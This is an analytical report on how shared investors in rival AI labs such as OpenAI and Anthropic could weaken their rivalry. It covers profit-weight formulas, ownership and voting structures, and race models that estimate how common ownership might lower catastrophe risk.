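# Common ownership of rival AI firms and its effect on the AI race

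## What is common ownership, and why might it slow an AI race?

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in competing firms. Anyone who invests in a broad index fund takes part, since the fund holds shares in most of the large airlines, banks and drug makers. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that firms with the same owners have less reason to compete hard. Scholars of antitrust law, which protects competition, consider the likely results harmful: higher prices, lower investment and less innovation. Some investors now also hold stakes in several AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. If those labs are racing, and if racing raises the chance of a catastrophe, common ownership might do some good by weakening their rivalry.

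If an investor holds 10% of lab A and 10% of lab B, and a customer worth $100 million in profit switches from A to B, the investor gains $10 million through B and loses $10 million through A. Suppose B won that customer by releasing a model early, with less testing. If the model then causes a disaster, and customers abandon AI products or governments close the industry down, the investor loses on both holdings. An investor with a stake only in B would have had a $10 million gain to weigh against that risk, while the investor with both stakes had none. But if the early release had brought in new customers instead of A's existing ones, the investor with both stakes would have gained on B without losing anything on A, and might have favored releasing early.

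Common ownership differs from a cross-holding, in which one competitor owns shares in another. If A itself owned 10% of B, a tenth of B's profit would belong to A, and A's managers would have a reason to compete less hard against B, whoever A's shareholders were. Under common ownership, the shareholders have that reason, and it has to reach the managers somehow. *Common Ownership*, a guide for antitrust practitioners (Ederer and Tecu, 2025), reports that the 2023 US Merger Guidelines name both arrangements as concerns. Schmalz (2021), in *Recent Studies on Common Ownership, Firm Behavior, and Market Outcomes*, complains that some finance papers write "cross-ownership" when they mean shared outside investors.

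Shared owners could weaken rivalry in two ways, and the law treats them very differently. A unilateral effect occurs when B decides on its own to hold back because its owners also own A, which requires no contact between the firms. The term comes from merger analysis, and Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, treat a merger as the special case in which the same shareholders own and control 100% of both firms. A coordinated effect occurs when A and B reach an open or tacit understanding that both will hold back, perhaps with a shared investor's help. Most of the theory concerns unilateral effects. Kennedy and colleagues leave collusion out of their model, and Ederer and Tecu stress that the worry about common ownership does not depend on it.

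### Where the idea comes from

Economists normally assume that a firm maximises its own profit, reasoning that its shareholders would punish it otherwise. This assumption is harder to defend when the shareholders also own shares in the firm's rivals.

Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *The Competitive Stock Market as Cartel Maker*, imagined investors who deliberately buy shares in rival firms to weaken competition. Two people each own one of two competing firms. Each buys shares in the other's firm, both firms lose much of their reason to compete, and the two owners collect monopoly profits. Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, reached a similar result without assuming any such intent. Shareholders who dislike risk spread their money over many firms, and a firm that serves these shareholders will take its rivals' profits into account. Ederer and Tecu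 observe that the effect is the same whatever the motive. In the extreme case, where every investor owns shares in every firm, the firms in an industry behave like a single monopolist.

Schmalz argues that real portfolios show both patterns, since active fund managers as well as index funds now hold several firms in the same industry. An investor who buys into two AI labs because nobody can tell which will win has Rotemberg's motive and ends up with the incentives Rubinstein and Yaari described.

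The version that most economists now use comes from *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000). It distinguishes an investor's share of a firm's profits from their influence over its decisions. An investor with non-voting shares receives profits but has no say in decisions, while a founder with special voting shares may have far more influence than their share of the profits would suggest. The framework therefore considers profit shares and influence separately, then combines them into a single number.

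### The profit weight

That number is the profit weight, λ, which is the value a firm puts on a dollar of a rival's profit relative to a dollar of its own. *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2020) sets out the two assumptions used to derive it.

The first is close to a definition. Let $\beta_{is}$ be the fraction of firm i that shareholder s owns, and let $\pi_i$ be the firm's profit. The shareholder cares about the return on the whole portfolio, which adds up the shareholder's slice of every firm's profit:

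$$v_s = \sum_k \beta_{ks}\,\pi_k$$

The second assumption carries the weight of the theory. Shareholders with different portfolios want different things from firm i, so its managers have to strike a balance. Suppose that they maximise a weighted sum of their shareholders' returns, and let $\gamma_{is}$ be the weight they give to shareholder s, which stands for that shareholder's control over the firm:

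$$Q_i = \sum_s \gamma_{is}\,v_s$$

Now put the first expression into the second and collect everything that multiplies the firm's own profit, then everything that multiplies each rival's. Dividing through by the term on own profit leaves an objective that is easy to read:

$$\pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_{ij}\,\pi_j, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \frac{\sum_s \gamma_{is}\,\beta_{js}}{\sum_s \gamma_{is}\,\beta_{is}}$$

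The weight λ that firm i puts on rival j's profit is the sum over all owners of (control of i times share of j), divided by the sum over all owners of (control of i times share of i). If no owner with any control over i holds shares in j, λ is 0 and the firms are full rivals. If λ is 1, the managers of i value a dollar earned by j as much as a dollar earned by i, as they would after a merger.

The formula requires a control weight for each shareholder. Most studies assume that control equals ownership, so a 10% holder has a control weight of 0.1. If one investor holds 10% of both lab i and lab j, that investor adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the rest of each lab belongs to 9,000 small shareholders with 0.01% apiece, none of whom owns shares in both labs. Those in lab i own 90% of it, but together they add only 0.00009 to the denominator because each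 holding is squared. λ is then about 0.99, so the two competitors are close to being one firm even though the investor owns only a tenth of each.

Suppose lab i also has a founder who holds 40% of it and nothing of lab j. The top of the fraction stays at 0.01, but the bottom rises to 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, ignoring the small holders, so λ falls to 0.01/0.17, or about 0.06. The managers of lab i would then value winning a $100 million contract away from lab j at about $94 million, whereas in the first case they would see almost no point in winning it.

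The founder changes only lab i's incentives. Lab j still has no large owner besides the common investor, so its weight on lab i's profit stays near 1. Lab j would hold back from competing with lab i, but lab i would not do the same. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson's later paper, *Common Ownership in America*, splits the profit weight λ into two factors. One measures how similar the two firms' lists of owners are, and it is the same in both directions. The other compares how concentrated each firm's owners are, and it accounts for all of the asymmetry. Among large US companies, differences in owner concentration explained between roughly a third and a half of the variation in profit weights. A large shareholder with no stake in the rivals therefore preserves a firm's incentive to compete, however many index funds also own its shares.

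Backus and colleagues also work through an in-between case with two firms. In each firm, small investors own 60% of the shares, a large investor with no other stake in the industry owns 20%, and an investor with the same stake in both firms owns the other 20%. Each firm then has a λ of one half towards the other. A third firm in the same market, wholly owned by one person with no other holdings, has a λ of 0 towards both.

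Some results of the formula are hard to believe. In the first case above, λ would still be close to 1 if the common investor held 1% of each lab instead of 10%, as long as everyone else's holdings were small enough. λ can also exceed 1. If the only sizeable investors in a firm hold 1% of it and 2% of its rival, λ is 2, and managers who took the theory literally would transfer profits to the rival if they could. Finance scholars call this tunnelling, and it cheats the shareholders who own only the first firm.

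The control weight is the formula's weak point. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson know of no formal model of shareholder voting which implies that control equals ownership. Ederer and Tecu note that a 49% stake may bring decisive influence if the other shares are scattered, but none if somebody else has 51%. If control grew with the square of the holding, which favours large owners, λ in the founder case would drop from 0.06 to about 0.015. If the founder held a majority of the votes and used them, a control weight of zero for everyone else would be more realistic, and λ would be 0. Managers might also serve themselves and ignore every shareholder. The formula can represent all of these arrangements, so determining which one describes a given lab requires other evidence.

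### From profit weights to market concentration

Antitrust agencies gauge how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. On the usual scale a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. The modified index, MHHI, adds a term for shared owners. With $s_i$ for the market share of firm i,

$$\text{MHHI} = \sum_i s_i^2 + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j$$

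Two labs of equal size with λ near 1 in both directions have an MHHI of about 10,000, the same as a monopoly. With the founder at one of them, it is about 7,650. Much of the empirical literature relies on this index, but Backus and colleagues (2020) warn against reading it as a measure of common ownership. It depends on market shares, which themselves result from how firms compete. Its link to profit margins also holds only in one model, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Labs in a race choose how fast to go and how much to test. The profit weight suits that setting better because it describes what a firm is trying to achieve and can be used in a model of any decision, including research and development.

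### How far profit weights have risen

For decades the theory had little practical relevance, because few investors held large stakes in several competitors. Backus and colleagues calculated λ for every pair of firms in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1980 to 2017. They used the quarterly reports that US investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares must file. The average λ rose from just over 0.2 to almost 0.7 over that period.

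Most of the increase in average λ came from institutions replacing individual shareholders and holding ever more similar, diversified portfolios. The share of a typical firm not held by these institutions fell from around 60% to around 20% over the period. People often blame the increase on the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, whose combined holding in the average S&P 500 firm grew from about 6% in 2000 to 21% at the end of 2017. The timing does not fit that explanation well, because average λ had already reached 0.5 by 1999.

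The theory implies these weights, given who owns what and the assumption that control equals ownership. Nobody observed managers valuing a rival's dollar at 70 cents. Taken strictly, the same calculations imply that more than a tenth of S&P 500 firms would be tunnelling profits to other companies by 2017. Backus and colleagues call such predictions "unrealistically strong" and take them as a sign that economists do not yet understand how shareholders' wishes turn into company decisions.

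Two further features of the data limit what they can show about AI. The average covers all pairs of firms in the index, most of which do not compete with each other, so its rise shows only that the potential for softer competition has grown. The sample also leaves out companies with controlling shareholders or special classes of shares, because the formula is misleading for them. This excludes Alphabet and Facebook, both now among the main developers of AI. Independent labs that have not listed their shares never appear in such data, though Ederer and Tecu cite studies that find considerable common ownership among start-ups backed by venture capital.

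### What the safety argument needs

Antitrust critics and safety advocates both assume that common ownership weakens rivalry between firms, so evidence that shared owners have no effect on firms would count against both. They disagree about whether weaker rivalry is good. *Characteristics Design* (Miyashita, 2026) finds that common ownership can leave society better off even in ordinary markets. It models firms that choose what kind of product to make as well as how much of it, and the benefit arises because firms avoid competing with each other by making more varied products instead of cutting output. The safety case rests on a different claim, that danger is one of the things rivalry produces in a race towards powerful AI.

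Shared owners can reduce that danger only if they hold stakes in enough of the leading labs, and if those stakes are large enough to matter alongside those of founders and other big holders. In a simulation by Backus and colleagues, a single competitor with no overlapping owners greatly reduced the predicted effect of common ownership on prices. Similarly, a lab without shared owners could keep up the competitive pressure on the rest.

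Common owners must also want a slower or safer race. The profit weight covers only rivals' profits, so it leaves out harm to people who own no shares in AI companies. Pacing means deliberately developing AI capabilities more slowly than is technically possible. An investor might welcome it if haste only moves customers from one lab to another, but oppose it if haste makes the whole industry grow.

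The common owners' wishes must then reach the people who run the labs. Kennedy and colleagues doubt that this happens easily. Their research was paid for by the Investment Company Institute, the trade association of US investment funds. They argue that minority stakes may not bring influence, that managers need pay that rewards them for holding back, and that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware also owe duties to shareholders who own no rivals. Schmalz replies that influence may be unnecessary, because if the largest owners are diversified and passive, nobody is pushing the firm to compete aggressively. This argument is weaker for a lab whose founder has a large stake and wants to win.

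Finally, the law must allow investors to hold shares in rival labs and to do what they then do with them. In 2024 a group of US states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. An investor who asks two competing labs to slow down would be making a similar request.

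## Which investors hold stakes in several AI developers?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have at least 95 investors in common. The profit weight λ depends on how much of each lab an investor owns and controls, and most of the venture funds among the 95 own too little to affect it. The large overlapping stakes belong to technology companies, and the largest such stake in Anthropic carries no voting rights.

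### Venture and growth funds

In June 2026, the magazine WIRED found that roughly 90 venture capital firms and other money managers had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, NDTV reported. WIRED used data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. The shared investors made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's. By September there were at least 95, out of about 230 investors in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), so the proportions had hardly changed. The shared investors include Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Coatue Management and Altimeter Capital Management. Many of the 90 had also invested in xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in 2026.

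These counts are approximate. Private deals are hard to trace, so PitchBook may have missed some investors. It also lists some that bought their shares from employees or early backers rather than in a funding round.

Investing in rival start-ups used to be taboo for venture firms. A firm would pick one start-up in a new field, buy a large stake, take a board seat and avoid investing in its rivals, partly because founders feared that a shared investor would leak their plans. When Facebook went public, Accel Partners owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on the board. Benchmark Capital held 11% of Uber on similar terms.

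More than 20 venture firms turned Anthropic down in its early days, and much of its first money came from people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Sound Ventures, run by the talent manager Guy Oseary, was one of the first firms to back both Anthropic and OpenAI. It already owned part of OpenAI when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pitched it around 2023. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the firm asked Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for permission before it invested in Anthropic.

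By February 2026, the largest funds were investing in rival AI developers. Sequoia, an OpenAI investor since 2021, and Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, were about to join Anthropic's latest funding round, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors*. The growth investing arm of JPMorgan Chase held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz had backed OpenAI and xAI. Iconiq, an Anthropic investor, became a part-owner of OpenAI when OpenAI bought a company in which Iconiq held shares.

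The labs' need for money explains much of this overlap. Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion by September 2026 and OpenAI more than $180 billion, whereas Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public and Uber roughly $20 billion. Labs that need such sums can't easily refuse a fund just because it also backs a rival. The funds have grown too, and few of their managers want to explain to clients why they invested in neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, likens the approach to buying an index fund of technology stocks. It spreads risk, which is the motive Rotemberg gives for common ownership.

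Some investors defend holding stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic by arguing that the two barely compete, since OpenAI sells mainly to consumers and Anthropic to software developers. If they were right, common ownership would have little competition to reduce. But the Los Angeles Times notes that OpenAI has been promoting a tool for developers and that Claude has become popular with consumers.

Several prominent funds still back either OpenAI or Anthropic but not both, which lowers λ. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital have invested in OpenAI, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst have invested in Anthropic. Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, described his firm as "serial monogamists".

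In 2024 Menlo also created a special purpose vehicle, a fund set up for a single investment, which pooled money from many small investors into a $750 million holding in Anthropic. Those investors may own shares in rival labs, but Menlo, which backs only Anthropic, controls the vehicle and any influence the holding brings.

Even the largest venture stakes are much smaller than Accel's 11.4% stake in Facebook. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Iconiq's stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $17 billion and Menlo's more than $14 billion. Each is between 1% and 2% of Anthropic's value of about $1.1 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Altimeter reportedly invested $2 billion in the May 2026 round, which bought about 0.2% of Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion.

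### Technology companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's parent, Alphabet, owns a large part of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with those models. Their stakes are therefore cross-holdings. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, so it is a common owner of the two labs and also profits from their spending.

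| Owner | Share of Anthropic | Share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | 1.8%, rising to about 6% |
| Alphabet | 13.7% | no confirmed stake |
| Microsoft | 1.3% | about 23% |
| Nvidia | 2.6% | about 4% |

The first two Anthropic figures come from an amended stock-market filing of November 2026, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Siegler (2026) estimated the rest in March, in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, by working backwards from the sums invested and the labs' valuations. Anthropic has since issued more shares, some of which Microsoft and Nvidia bought, so the figures in the lower half of the table are rough. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists Google among OpenAI's owners, but Google does not appear in Siegler's breakdown. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, holds about 13% of OpenAI. Together, SoftBank,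 Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would own almost half of OpenAI if all the promised investments went ahead.

Amazon's interest in Anthropic is larger than the table suggests. It invested mostly through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Amazon converted all of them, it would own 23.8% of Anthropic, but it has chosen not to waive a cap on its ownership. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the conversion prices at about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83. At that price, the unconverted notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares would, so 23.8% is the better measure of how much Amazon stands to gain from Anthropic's success.

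Amazon has also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It pays $15 billion at the start and the remaining $35 billion only if OpenAI meets certain conditions, which may include a stock-market listing. By Siegler's estimates, Amazon will be the only company with more than 5% of both labs if it invests the full amount.

These holdings are valuable but secondary for Amazon's and Alphabet's shareholders. Using prices from just before the listing, Asianet Newsable calculated that Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about 5% of Amazon's market value, or 9% to 10% if all the notes were converted. The figure for Alphabet was about 4%.

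### Index managers and the new listings

Index managers such as the Big Three hold shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which gives them an indirect interest in the independent labs. In 2017, the Big Three held an average of 21% of S&P 500 companies. If they hold the same share of Amazon and Alphabet today, their funds have a claim on about 6% of Anthropic (21% of the 28.4% that those two companies hold). The same calculation through Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia gives about 7% of OpenAI.

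On these rough numbers, the Big Three's funds are larger common owners of the two labs than any venture firm. But the funds can't vote the labs' shares, because those belong to Amazon, Microsoft and the others. Any influence would have to pass through the technology company's managers and then the lab's.

Stock-market investors can now buy direct stakes in some AI developers. SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion and giving these investors a share in xAI along with the rocket business. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI remains private but may list in 2027.

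Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. Few shares will be available at first, because the offering covered about 980 million of some 13 billion, and most earlier investors cannot sell freely for up to 180 days, or up to a year for the founders and the largest holders. As those restrictions end, venture funds can sell, and index funds will probably be among the buyers. If OpenAI lists too, common ownership could shift from dozens of funds with tiny stakes to a few fund managers with sizeable stakes in every listed developer.

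### Sovereign and public funds

MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI and is OpenAI's partner in Stargate, a data center project. In February 2026 it was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic, which would have given it a stake in three of the largest US labs. Anthropic was then valued at $380 billion, so even $900 million would have bought less than 0.25% of the company. Singapore's GIC has invested more in Anthropic, reportedly over $4.5 billion in total.

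A government could also create a common owner by setting up a public fund with a stake in every US lab. The fund could hold the same percentage of each, including labs that private investors had avoided or could not invest in. The terms of its shares would matter more than their number. Under the theory, a fund that owned 10% of every lab but had no votes would not change the weight each lab gives to its rivals' profits.

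### Who controls the labs

Anthropic separates ownership from control more than most companies do. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon and Alphabet together own about two thirds of the Class N shares.

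A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder also owns around 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, these ordinary shares make up about 13% of the company and bring the founders' total to roughly 61% of the votes.

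But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds another special share, elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as giving the founders more power than the Trust, because they can overrule it if the employees side with them. He thinks the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough of the founders have left. Whether the founders or the Trust have more power, neither depends on Amazon's or Alphabet's votes.

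Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. They therefore have a legal basis, which directors of an ordinary company might lack, for giving up some profit.

OpenAI has converted to the same legal form. Siegler stresses that none of the technology companies with stakes in OpenAI has a controlling one, and suspects that they stayed below that level to avoid trouble with regulators.

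Other leading developers are parts of larger companies, so whoever controls the parent controls the lab. Elon Musk has power over xAI through SpaceX shares that carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg also has extra votes at Meta. Google's AI work belongs to Alphabet, which has several classes of shares too. An investor who wants a stake in Google's lab must also buy a stake in Alphabet's search and advertising business, and may care much more about that business.

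### Rough estimates of the profit weights

The stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI allow a crude estimate of the weight that Anthropic would put on OpenAI's profit. Suppose that control equals ownership. Use the holdings in the table, treat the founders as one owner with 13% of Anthropic and nothing in OpenAI, and ignore everybody else. If Amazon completes its investment in OpenAI, the formula gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{0.147 \times 0.06 + 0.013 \times 0.23 + 0.026 \times 0.04}{0.147^2 + 0.137^2 + 0.13^2 + 0.013^2 + 0.026^2} \approx \frac{0.013}{0.058} \approx 0.22$$

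Anthropic would then value a dollar of OpenAI's profit at about 22 cents. Counting only Amazon's first payment lowers the figure to about 11 cents. Treating Amazon's remaining Anthropic notes as shares makes little difference, because it increases both the numerator and the denominator.

The venture funds hardly affect this result. Ninety funds that each owned 0.3% of both labs would add 90 × 0.003 × 0.003, or about 0.0008, to the numerator. Amazon's stakes alone add almost 0.009. Removing all ninety funds would lower λ by little more than 0.01, so WIRED's count could double or halve without changing the labs' incentives much.

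Control matters even more. Amazon and Alphabet have no votes at Anthropic, and the founders have a majority. If control follows votes and the founders own nothing in OpenAI, then λ is close to 0 and Anthropic competes fully with OpenAI despite their shared investors. The Trust fits the formula badly because the model describes people who want returns on their portfolios, and the trustees' job is to pursue something else. The Trust has great influence over the board but no share of any firm's profit, so if it had complete control, the top and bottom of the fraction would both be 0 and λ would be undefined.

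The numbers for cross-holdings are firmer because they do not depend on votes at the lab. Alphabet owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so it gains about 14 cents from each dollar of Anthropic's profit. Microsoft gains about 23 cents from each dollar of OpenAI's profit, and Amazon gains up to 24 cents from each dollar of Anthropic's. These investors also earn money by selling chips and cloud services to the labs. A stake gives only its owner a reason to compete less hard, so Alphabet has some reason to go easier on Anthropic, but Anthropic has no matching reason to go easier on Alphabet's Gemini models.

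Among the large listed companies, the weights depend on the index managers' stakes and on founders' votes. If three index managers each own 7% of two companies, for a total equal to the Big Three's 21% average, and every other shareholder is tiny, the formula puts λ near 1 in both directions. The S&P 500 average of almost 0.7 is a more cautious guide to a widely held company such as Microsoft.

If one of the companies also has a founder who holds 10% of its stock and none of its rival's, the weight it places on its rival's profit (λ) drops to about 0.6 when control equals ownership. If the founder's shares carry 60% of the votes and control follows votes, λ drops to about 0.1. These round numbers are invented, but they illustrate how extra votes at a company like Meta give the founder's wish to win far more influence without changing how much the index managers own. Alphabet's share classes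 also lower its λ, so Microsoft probably has more reason to avoid hurting Alphabet's profits than the reverse.

### Developers outside the overlap

The PitchBook counts compare OpenAI with Anthropic, and in part with xAI, but leave out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. An investor's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic give the Chinese developers no reason to hold back, nor do they give the two US labs a reason to hold back against Chinese competitors.

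Common ownership of the US labs could weaken their rivalry with each other but leave their race against Chinese labs as intense as before. An investor with equal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic loses nothing when a customer moves between them, but bears the full loss when a customer leaves OpenAI for a Chinese model, just as an investor in OpenAI alone would.

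## How would shared owners change a lab's incentive to race?

A lab that speeds up earns money sooner and is more likely to beat its rivals, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would partly harm others. If the lab's profit weight λ is above zero, it gives some weight to its rivals' losses, so beating them is worth less to it and a catastrophe that harms them is worse for it. Models of AI races give a rough estimate of how much slower such a lab would go.

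### Enmity between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

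A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A lab that cares only about its own profit, and earns nothing if it loses, has an enmity of 1.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The expected cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

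$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if the fraction is above 1. Less enmity makes the race safer, and so do fewer teams.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They do not discuss shared owners, but the profit weight fits their model. A lab that values a rival's dollar at λ gets λ from the rival's success, while a full rival gets nothing, so enmity is e = 1 − λ. With two teams and μ = 1, full rivals choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A λ of 0.2 lowers that chance to 37.5%, and a λ of 0.5 is enough for both teams to take full precautions.

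### A race with a prize and a shared hazard

The teams above choose their precautions once, and waiting does not make anyone safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which time matters. N labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, which rules out the possibility that competition raises this share. It chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

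The more capability research a lab does, the sooner it finishes. Going slower lets the lab accumulate more safety knowledge before it builds its most dangerous systems, but it also means spending more months running systems that could fail. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

Gan measures danger by the hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. The model needs four more quantities:

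- V is the value of a month: the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when the labs take one month longer. A V of 1% means a fall of 0.01.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or what a lab loses by receiving its payoff a month later.
- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize (here it does not mean a firm's profit). Each surviving lab keeps an equal part of the rest, whether or not it wins.
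- κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$.

When all N labs are level, each wins the prize with probability 1/N. Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's probability by about κ(N − 1)/N². That increase is worth a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of the lab's total expected payoff, and receiving the money sooner adds a further fraction r.

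Against this, the lab's own systems carry one Nth of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month earlier raises cumulative hazard by V/N. The lab stops speeding up when this cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A lab will delay another month only if doing so cuts cumulative hazard by at least that amount.

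A joint decision-maker who sets one pace for every lab has a much lower threshold for slowing down. One of the labs will win the prize at any pace, so going faster doesn't improve the decision-maker's chance of getting it. The decision-maker also counts the whole hazard, so the condition becomes V = r.

In Gan's main scenario there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, π is 0.5 and κ is 7.5% a month. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. The racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the joint hurdle of 0.25%. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points of the racing hurdle, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest incentive 7.5. Racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a joint decision-maker, they would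 use 0.06% of their computing power for that research, finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk.

These numbers describe a scenario and do not predict what real labs will do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that produces this result. Gan acknowledges that the contest incentive is large mostly because of this assumption.

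κ could be much lower in reality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies which enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about customers and regulation. Some studies they cite find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that holds for AI, there is less of a contest for shared owners to soften. A decisive contest, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely, is usually at least as dangerous as a less decisive one, according to *Information Hazards in AI Races*.

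Gan also fits the model to a 25% risk of catastrophe. The racing hurdle then falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the joint hurdle, and a joint decision-maker would reduce the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The contest incentive accounts for 44% of the gap in risk between racing and joint control, compared with 65% in the main scenario. Each figure averages two calculations, because the result depends on whether the contest incentive or the hazard externality is removed first. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50% research share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push them past that share.

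Slowing down helps only if safety knowledge grows during the delay. When Gan sets that growth to zero, V is negative at every pace, because delay only adds months of exposure. Even a single owner with full control of all the labs would then have no reason to slow them down.

### Adding the profit weight

The labs in Gan's model have no shared owners. This report extends the model by assuming that each lab maximises its own payoff plus λ times each rival's payoff, and that all the labs are level and use the same λ.

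1. Finishing a month earlier changes the lab's own payoff by r + κ(N − 1)π/N − V/N, as before.
2. It lowers each rival's payoff by V/N, because a catastrophe would destroy the rival too, and by κπ/N, because the rival is now less likely to win the prize. The rival's own finishing date stays the same, so r does not appear.
3. The lab stops speeding up when its own gain equals λ times the combined loss of its N − 1 rivals:

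$$r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N} - \frac{V}{N} = \lambda(N-1)\left(\frac{V}{N} + \frac{\kappa\pi}{N}\right)$$

Multiplying by N and collecting the terms in V gives the new hurdle:

$$V = \frac{Nr + (1-\lambda)\,\kappa(N-1)\pi}{1+\lambda(N-1)}$$

This equals Gan's racing hurdle when λ = 0 and the joint hurdle r when λ = 1. The table applies it to the main scenario. The research shares and risks in the middle rows are approximate because they are interpolated between Gan's published results.

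| Profit weight λ | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.06 | 6.96 | just over 25% | about 67% |
| 0.2 | 4.82 | about 10% | about 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | about 2% | just under 30% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Shared owners lower the hurdle in two ways. The top of the fraction shrinks because winning the prize from a rival is worth less, and the bottom grows because the lab counts more of the hazard. At λ = 0.2, the first change alone would lower the hurdle from 8.25% to 6.75%, and the second divides that by 1.4, giving 4.82%. The second change accounts for more than half of the reduction at this λ, and it depends on the shared owners losing money in a catastrophe.

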